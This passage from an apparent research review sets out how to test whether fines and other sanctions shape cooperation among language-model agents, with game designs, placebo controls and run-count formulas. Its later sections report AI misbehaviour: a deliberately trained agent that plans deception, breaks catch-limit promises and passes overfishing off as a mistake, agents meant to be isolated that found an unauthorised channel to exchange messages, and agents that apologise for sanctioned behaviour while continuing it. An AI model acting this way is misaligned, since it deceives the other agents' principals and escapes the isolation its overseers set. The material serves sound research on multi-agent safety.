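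An easy check would be to show an agent the same fixed list of contributions in two versions of the game, calling the sanction "points" in both. Each point costs the agent one token, but it takes three tokens from the target in the first version and gives the target three in the second. An agent using points to encourage contributions should give them to low contributors in the first version and to high contributors in the second. So should an agent using them to make earnings more equal, since low contributors keep more tokens. An agent that gives points to low contributors in both versions is repeating a familiar pattern regardless of what the points do. The same test could show whether the agents in Teo's experiment that fined high contributors had mistaken points for a reward.

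Researchers could also use a game that isn't in the models' training data. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo proposes searching large public datasets for the game's payoffs and names before testing any model on it. But Barrie and Törnberg point out that researchers would also need a new account of how people behave in that game. An operator who only wants to know how the agents will behave doesn't need that account.

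Researchers could also use models trained only on old texts. *The PIMMUR Principles* mentions several, and a model trained on nothing written after 1950 cannot know about the experiments on punishment. These models are small, however, and researchers would learn little from them about the models that companies use.

### Groups made of copies

Human groups contain a mix of types. About 13 percent of participants in the 2006 experiment on choosing between groups both contributed a lot and punished from the start, so a random group of twelve would include at least one such person about 81 percent of the time. If twelve agents all run on the same model with the same prompt, they may all be punishers or none may be.

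The institution has no practical effect if no agent punishes, but the fines can be far too large if every agent does. In the four-member game, five punishment points are enough to deter a free rider, and assigning them takes 5 tokens from the punisher and 15 from the free rider. If three copies of the same model each assign five points, they spend 15 tokens in total and take away 45.

Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, does not create a mix of types. Teo tested this with a guessing game in which the winner is the player closest to two thirds of the average guess. People's guesses cluster at several values. The largest Qwen model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. Higher temperatures spread other models' guesses more widely around the same value but did not create new clusters. When Teo pooled agents with different settings, a measure of the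 spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

An experimenter can check whether a result is an artefact of one model by repeating the test with other models and with groups that mix them. If an institution works only in groups of copies of the same model, its success may depend on each agent predicting that the others will reason exactly as it does.

### A replication assembled step by step

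Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, encountered the lack of variety when they tried to reproduce a 2016 experiment on third-party punishment. In that experiment, an observer sees a player with 10 dollars share nothing and can pay 2 dollars to take 6 from the selfish player. A new player then decides how much to entrust to the observer. The experimenter triples that amount, and the observer chooses how much to return. People entrusted more to observers who had punished, and those observers returned more.

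GPT-4o agents at first punished 100 percent of the time, so there were no non-punishers for comparison. Cross and colleagues then gave the agents personas with different backgrounds and personalities, and some stopped punishing. But agents still trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. The researchers next added a prompt asking agents what kind of person their partner was and how that person might respond.

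| Average share of the money | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and the partner prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

The final version reproduces both human findings, but much of the match seems to be built into the design. The researchers kept adding parts until the effects appeared, and those parts favour the effects. When given personas, each agent also had to describe how it approached trust and fairness compared with maximising its own payoff. That description then influenced both whether it punished and how much it returned, so it is unsurprising that the two went together. The partner prompt told agents to think about their partner's character when almost all they knew was whether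 the partner had punished.

The result was not entirely built into the design, because no prompt told agents to trust punishers. Cross and colleagues also tried the finished design on a second human experiment, in which players in a public goods game could gossip and vote to exclude others. The design reproduced three of six effects at first, and five after they added a prompt about the best long-term strategy. A prompt about emotions did not help. The initial three out of six is the most convincing part of the study, because the researchers had not yet adjusted the design to fit the second experiment.

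The finished design also produced a new prediction. Agents punished 64.8 percent of the time when they knew that others would learn of it, and 48.9 percent of the time when it stayed private. Cross and colleagues interpret the difference as the share of punishment that people do for their reputation, but they have not tested this on people, and so far the result has been shown only for GPT-4o with these prompts.

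### Simulating people and running agents

Bin Tareaf grades findings on a ladder with three levels:

- An exploratory finding holds under the standard prompt in at least one model.
- A robust finding also keeps its direction in at least 80 percent of the altered set-ups, in three or more families of models, and does not reverse when the payoffs change.
- A transferable finding also matches the human data within a margin fixed in advance, and the transcripts suggest that it arises in the same way as among people.

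No finding in SILICA reached the top level of the ladder, and only the formation of naming conventions reached the middle level. Every other finding, including the drop in contributions under punishment, is exploratory. Bin Tareaf added the ladder after publishing the study plan, so its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

The ladder suits researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people. A result that depends on the order of two actions, or on every agent being a copy of one model, is not reliable evidence about human groups. But for an operator who wants to know how a particular population of agents will behave, the prompt and the model are parts of the system being run, so a result that depends on them can still be correct for that system. *The PIMMUR Principles* accordingly exempts studies of machine collectives from its requirements.

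This changes which checks an operator needs. If the real population will be identical copies, a test with varied personas would be less realistic, even if it made the agents more like people. Sensitivity to the prompt matters whenever somebody edits the prompt or replaces the model, so the operator should repeat the test after each change. The operator does not need the top level of the ladder, since the agents do not have to resemble people.

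The operator may even want the opposite of what the middle level requires. The finding on naming conventions met that requirement partly because it did not reverse when matching names lost points. But if a fine is supposed to work by changing the payoffs, the operator needs agents that respond to them.

Training data remain a problem for both. An agent that recognises a public goods game in a test may not recognise the same dilemma in a shared computing budget. Deployed agents also usually have no stated payoffs. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a firm's purchasing agent that is instructed to get favourable terms but may also try to help the seller's agent. Its instructions and training determine which of these aims it treats as important, and a game with explicit points can't reveal that.

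They suggest restoring the deployed system to an earlier moment from its logs, then replaying it without the means of sanctioning. If the behaviour disappears, the sanctions were maintaining it. They also warn that agents may apologise and promise to change when sanctioned, then carry on as before. The replay should therefore measure what the agents do, and a harsher sanction that produces only a longer apology should count as a failure.

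## Designing a test that the institution could fail

If contributions are high after an operator introduces fines, they might have been high anyway. A useful test can produce results that count against the institution, and the operator specifies those results before seeing any data. Many of the experiments described so far could not have produced such results because they had no comparison group or their agents cooperated without sanctions.

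### Changing one rule and nothing else

Two papers from 2026 propose testing the rules of a group as well as the models in it. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* proposes testing the "model-in-institution", because a model can behave well under one set of rules and badly under another. Its proposed experiments would vary the model family, the task, the shared resource, the mix of agents, how the group enforces its rules, and how members can make amends after a violation. Making amends matters because a fine can stop one offence without getting the offender to cooperate again. The paper reports no experiments, and according to its poster, measuring whole groups quickly becomes complex and costly.

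In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes comparing matched populations, which have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Human societies can't be matched this way because their members and histories also differ. Törnberg recommends changing several rules in combination, since one rule may work only alongside another. Törnberg also recommends measuring what a group achieves separately from whether it stays within the limits people set. An institution could help a group achieve more while making it less likely to stay within those limits.

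Törnberg's example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents that Törnberg designed and runs. An agent's operator earns credits for adequate reviews and spends them on submissions, so free riders run out of credits without anyone fining them. Törnberg reports no results yet and expects that some agents may write superficial reviews to collect credits.

Chen has already used this approach in the token game on removing agents. In one version, the software removed the poorest agent if the group missed its target. Chen ran single-round games with GPT-5.1, with and without a sentence in the prompt naming the poorest agent as the one at risk. The software applied the same rule in both cases, but it removed the poorest agent in 81 percent of games with the sentence and 22 percent without it. The wording of a rule therefore needs its own control, because an experimenter who added a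 rule and its description together could easily mistake the effect of the description for the effect of the rule.

### Results that would refute each claim

The table covers five findings about people. For each finding, the middle column gives a result that would refute the claim that it also holds for agents. The right-hand column gives a result that would refute the claim that agents differ from people in this respect.

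| Finding about people | Would refute transfer | Would refute the denial of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment raises contributions | Agents that free ride without fines contribute no more when free riders face fines larger than their gain | They contribute more, and a fined agent raises its contribution more than a copy that escaped the fine |
| Punishment raises net payoff in long games | After 50 rounds, groups with fines have earned no more than groups without, even if members can talk | Groups with fines have earned more, and spend less on fines as the game goes on |
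| Members come to prefer groups with sanctions | Agents join equally often whether the sanctioning group has earned more or less than the other | Agents join more often when it has earned more, and start to punish after joining |
| Chosen rules outperform imposed ones | When software overrides votes at random, agents cooperate equally under a chosen and an imposed rule | Agents that voted the same way cooperate more when their vote decided |
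| Misdirected punishment predicts collapse | Early fines on contributors are unrelated to later contributions, and blocking such fines changes nothing | Groups with more such fines contribute less later, and blocking them raises contributions |

Most results in the right-hand column have two parts because a human result transfers to agents only if the effect has the same direction and occurs for a comparable reason. Agents that contribute more under a punishment rule but ignore the fines would show the same effect as humans for a different reason.

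"No more" and "equally" also need definitions. *Bias Cascade* (2026) counts punishment in its public goods game as effective if final contributions are higher with it than without it. Even if fines did nothing, chance would satisfy this rule about half the time. The paper describes a case in which simulated agents punished low contributors and then kept contributing more without further fines. This is the opposite of what Bin Tareaf and Teo found, and it deserves replication with a stricter rule.

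A stricter rule starts from the smallest effect that would matter to the operator, for example 2 tokens out of 20. The operator then calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between groups with and without fines:

- If the whole interval is below 2 tokens, the institution has failed.
- If the whole interval is above zero, fines raise contributions. They may still do so by less than the operator needs, as with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7.
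- If the interval runs from −1 to 5, the test has not settled anything and needs more runs.

In the last case, a difference that is not statistically significant can be mistaken for evidence that fines do nothing. When comparing agents with people, Bin Tareaf avoids this mistake by counting contributions as matching only if a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within 2 tokens of zero, a margin set before the first run.

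By these standards, no existing experiment settles the first row of the table. Most of Bin Tareaf's agents did little free riding, so there was little to correct. Teo's agents did more, but their prompts included no information about the fines they had received.

The operator must also decide which models the claim covers. A failure with one model is enough to reject the institution for populations running on that model. A claim about language model agents in general needs tests on models from several developers, and the experimenter should decide beforehand how many of the models must give the same result.

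### Finding free riding first

The worked design below uses the four-member game from the start, with 20 tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.4. The first step is to run the game without sanctions to check that members free ride, because if they already contribute 19 tokens, no institution can raise contributions by 2. A reasonable threshold is an average contribution of at most 10 tokens over the last five of ten rounds.

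An operator whose agents stay above the threshold may not need sanctions, but can still test whether adding them does harm. A researcher who wants to know if fines can stop free riding needs another model, or a prompt that tells agents to care only about their own payoff. If the researcher uses the prompt, the result applies only to agents with that instruction.

The operator should use new runs for the main comparison. Some populations fall below the threshold by chance in the first step and would contribute more the next time even if nothing changed. If the operator compared the first runs with later runs that had fines, this rebound would look like an effect of the fines.

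Scripted agents can show whether the software works. Bin Tareaf ran simple programs that, like many people, adjust their contributions to what others give. Their contributions fell from 9.6 to 1.4 tokens over ten rounds. The game could therefore reproduce the decline seen in human groups, so the language model agents' flat or rising contributions were not a fault of the software. To test fines, the operator could script free riders that start contributing after they lose tokens. If their contributions don't rise when fines are available, the program has an error.

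Another inexpensive check adapts Teo's method of asking agents for a single decision while varying, from 0 to 20 tokens, what the prompt said the others would contribute. An operator could instead vary the fine that the agent's record shows for the previous round. If agents contribute the same amount after a fine of 30 tokens as after no fine, the full experiment is unlikely to find that fines deter.

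### Four versions of the game

The main experiment compares four versions, each played by new groups of the same agents:

1. With no sanctions, members see what the others contributed and go on to the next round.
2. In the placebo version, members can also give each other 0 to 10 points after each round. The prompt explains that points are free and do not affect earnings.
3. With peer punishment, the second stage is the same, except that each point costs the sender one token and takes three from the target.
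4. With central enforcement, members have the same harmless points as in the placebo version, and the software also takes 0.75 tokens for every token a member keeps.

Adding a second stage makes fines possible, but it also lengthens the prompt, requires agents to judge each other's contributions, and suggests to them that contributions matter. The placebo controls for these other changes. The market experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues lacked this control because it had no version with the notices but without the fines. The placebo is an imperfect match, since agents may assign points more readily when doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff.

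The central fine is large enough to deter, because a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 and is fined 15, the same amount five punishment points would take. Under peer punishment the agents choose the amounts themselves, and the Llama 3 agents tested by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues seem to have chosen penalties too small to deter anyone. The operator should therefore record how many full free riders lost more than 12 tokens to punishment. If few did, these agents punish too little, and the experiment can't show that adequate fines fail.

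Three measurements cover most of what can go wrong:

- The average contribution over the last five rounds is the main outcome.
- Net payoff over all ten rounds shows whether the fines were worth their cost. To put it on the efficiency scale that Alsobay and colleagues used, subtract 20 and divide by 12. The central authority should charge the group one token for every three it takes, as peers pay. Otherwise it will look better simply because it is free.
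- The targeting slope s shows who receives the punishment points. With 3-to-1 fines, it must be below −0.2 for contributing to pay.

Comparing all four versions can also show why an institution failed.

| Which versions raise contributions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Placebo, peer punishment and central enforcement, all equally | Agents respond to being asked to judge each other, and the fines add nothing |
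| Central enforcement only | Agents respond to fines but punish too little or punish the wrong members |
| Peer punishment and central enforcement equally, but not the placebo | Fines work whoever imposes them, so net payoff should decide between the two |
| None | These agents do not respond to fines of this size |

Agents could also contribute more under both kinds of fine because they recognise the experiment, so a successful result still needs the changed-payoff check described earlier.

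### How many runs

The number of runs for each version follows from a standard formula:

runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the operator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size δ. With σ = 3 tokens, detecting an effect of 4 tokens takes 9 runs per version, and detecting an effect of 2 tokens takes 36. These values are illustrative, and an operator should estimate σ from a pilot with the actual agents.

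Some outcomes can vary much more than others. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, the standard deviation of last-round contributions between runs was at most 2 tokens for every model. In the group-choice experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the standard deviation of average earnings ranged from 1.2 tokens for GPT-4o to 9.1 for o3-mini at medium effort. A test of net payoff may therefore need many more runs than a test of contributions.

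| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version for an effect of 4 tokens | Runs per version for an effect of 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 25 | 98 |
| 9 | 80 | 318 |

The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when samples are small, so ten runs are safer than nine. Making three comparisons between the four versions also increases the risk of a false positive. A simple correction for this raises the number of runs needed from 9 to 12 and from 36 to 48.

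With ten rounds and 36 runs, the four versions take about 10,000 model calls, which is affordable for most models. Many existing studies are much smaller. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had five runs for most models, enough to detect a difference of about 5.3 tokens if σ is 3. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model, group and information with three runs each. For any single combination, three runs could detect only an effect of at least about a third of the endowment, assuming the same relative spread. Broader comparisons can detect smaller effects, because comparing games with a certain end to games with an uncertain end can use all 108 runs.

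Agents in the same run do not count as separate observations, because each reacts to what the others did. If the four members of each group always made the same choices, treating 36 runs as 144 independent agents would make the margin of error look half as large as it is. Vaid tested whether cheating spreads further when agents' links are random than when they are clustered. The experiment had more than 9,000 agent sessions but only 12 networks, and Vaid acknowledges that it had little power to detect a difference between 34 and 26 percent.

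An operator should also check that agents in different runs cannot reach a shared folder or server. Törnberg reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal security evaluations found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Repeating one prompt many times can create false confidence. In four of Bin Tareaf's models, final contributions without punishment did not vary measurably across 30 runs. Further runs with the same prompt would add almost nothing, but a different wording might change the result. The operator could instead divide 36 runs equally among six wordings and use the same wordings in all four versions. Vaid similarly used 14 programming problems in most experiments, with six agents per problem in each condition.

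### Fixing the plan in advance

An experimenter who looks at the data before choosing an analysis can usually find some round, model or measure in which fines seem to work. A registered plan prevents this by fixing the models, prompts, main outcome, smallest effect that would count as success, and number of runs before the experiment starts. It should also specify how to treat unreadable answers.

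Several of the studies covered here planned their analyses this way, though some plans are easier for outsiders to check than others:

- Vaid wrote a protocol before each of the 17 experiments and stored it in the project's repository. Each protocol included a range in which Vaid expected the result to fall. Language models that did not know which condition an agent was in confirmed the cases of cheating. The protocols will become public only with the published article.
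- Bin Tareaf published a dated analysis plan about three hours before the first recorded run, but did not turn it into a formal registration that nobody could change. It has stayed unmodified since.
- Hyland-Wood and colleagues registered each of their four studies of the simulated town.
- Among the studies of people, Lo Iacono and colleagues registered their criteria for a successful replication, and Alsobay and colleagues registered the conditions and sample sizes of their second wave.

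Alsobay and colleagues divided their study into an exploratory wave and a confirmatory wave. This is a useful model for operators, who can freely try different prices and wordings as long as the final test uses new runs.

### One hostile member

An institution that works among cooperative agents may fail when one member doesn't want to cooperate. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) shows how much damage one agent can do in the GovSim fishery. The lake starts at its capacity of 100 tons, and there are 12 monthly rounds. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. They cannot fine or exclude anyone.

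The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports in which people mostly use chatbots to exploit others. The prompt gave every agent the same goal of maximising its long-term income, and included no instruction for the trained agents to be hostile. One trained agent then joined four ordinary ones.

| Fifth member of the group | Groups that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
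|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Agent trained on texts about helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Agent trained on texts about exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |

In every run, the agent trained on exploitative users privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When it promised to limit its catch, it broke the promise the following month 82 percent of the time. In one run, it planned a catch slightly above the agreed limit so that it could pass the excess off as a mistake.

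Most of the damage happened in the first month. The hostile agent caught 23.3 tons on average and the others 10 each, leaving 36.7 tons, which double to 73.4. If all five then caught 10 tons each, the lake would have 46.8 tons at the start of the third month, too little for five catches of 10. A fine that reformed the offender after its first catch would therefore come too late unless everybody also fished less for a while. A limit enforced by software would have blocked the catch. Groups can recover more easily in the public goods game in the main design, because members receive new tokens every round.

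The study found that discussion alone did not contain the hostile agent, which leaves open whether fines or catch limits would. The 15 groups came from three trained copies of the model with five runs each, so they are not fully independent. In a repeat with the OLMo 3.1 model, groups of ordinary agents collapsed about half the time even without a hostile member, which makes the harm from adding one harder to isolate. The kind of hostility also mattered. With an agent trained on texts about misaligned AI, 5 of 15 groups survived.

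Harmful behaviour can also spread in a public goods game. The 2024 review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* describes a network of Claude 2.1 agents in which the direct neighbours of malicious agents contributed much less in later rounds. Agents two steps away also reduced their contributions, but by less.

In the worked design, the operator could replace one of the four members with a scripted agent and repeat all the versions. One script should never contribute. Another should also use the institution to harm contributors, which is easy under peer punishment. When the other three contribute everything, a free rider earns 44 tokens. It can spend 30 of them on ten punishment points against each contributor and still keep 14, while each contributor falls from 24 tokens to −6. The agent cannot do this under central enforcement, or under peer punishment if the software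 rejects fines on members who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

The main measure is the net payoff of the three ordinary members. If collapse is the main concern, the operator can count collapsed groups instead, but a few runs without a collapse are weak evidence. A population that collapses in 20 percent of runs has about an 11 percent chance of getting through ten runs without a collapse. The operator would need 59 runs without a collapse to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 5 percent.

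### A new model and a longer game

Changing the model can reverse a result. Under a rule in Chen's game that removed the richest agent after a failed round, groups of Gemini 3 Pro agents lost 9 percent of their members on average, and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lost 58 percent. Chen recommends repeating the test after any change to the model, prompt, rules or resources. The repeat can be smaller than the original if the operator only needs to rule out a large drop. With σ = 3, nine or ten runs per version are usually enough to detect a loss of 4 tokens.

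A safeguard can pass a single-round test and still fail over several rounds. In Chen's single-round games, leaving out the sentence that named the poorest agent protected that agent well. When the games ran for three rounds, the poorest agent lost its place in 65 percent of them, because the other agents saw whom the software had removed and worked out the rule.

A longer game could also reveal a benefit from fines, since groups of people with punishment did better than groups without it over 50 rounds but not over 10. The operator should announce 10 rounds to some groups and 50 to others in the same words, because the way the prompt describes the ending may itself affect cooperation. Teo found that agents cooperated more when the prompt gave an 80 percent chance of another round than when it announced ten rounds, even though an 80 percent chance means only five rounds on average. Agents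 in both versions should also see equally complete records, or those in the longer game may forget early fines.

Total earnings over 50 rounds show whether the institution's benefits exceeded its costs, and earnings in the last ten rounds show whether it was still improving. If groups with fines still earn less than groups without them in the last ten rounds, the early cost of enforcement does not explain the gap, and playing longer is unlikely to close it.
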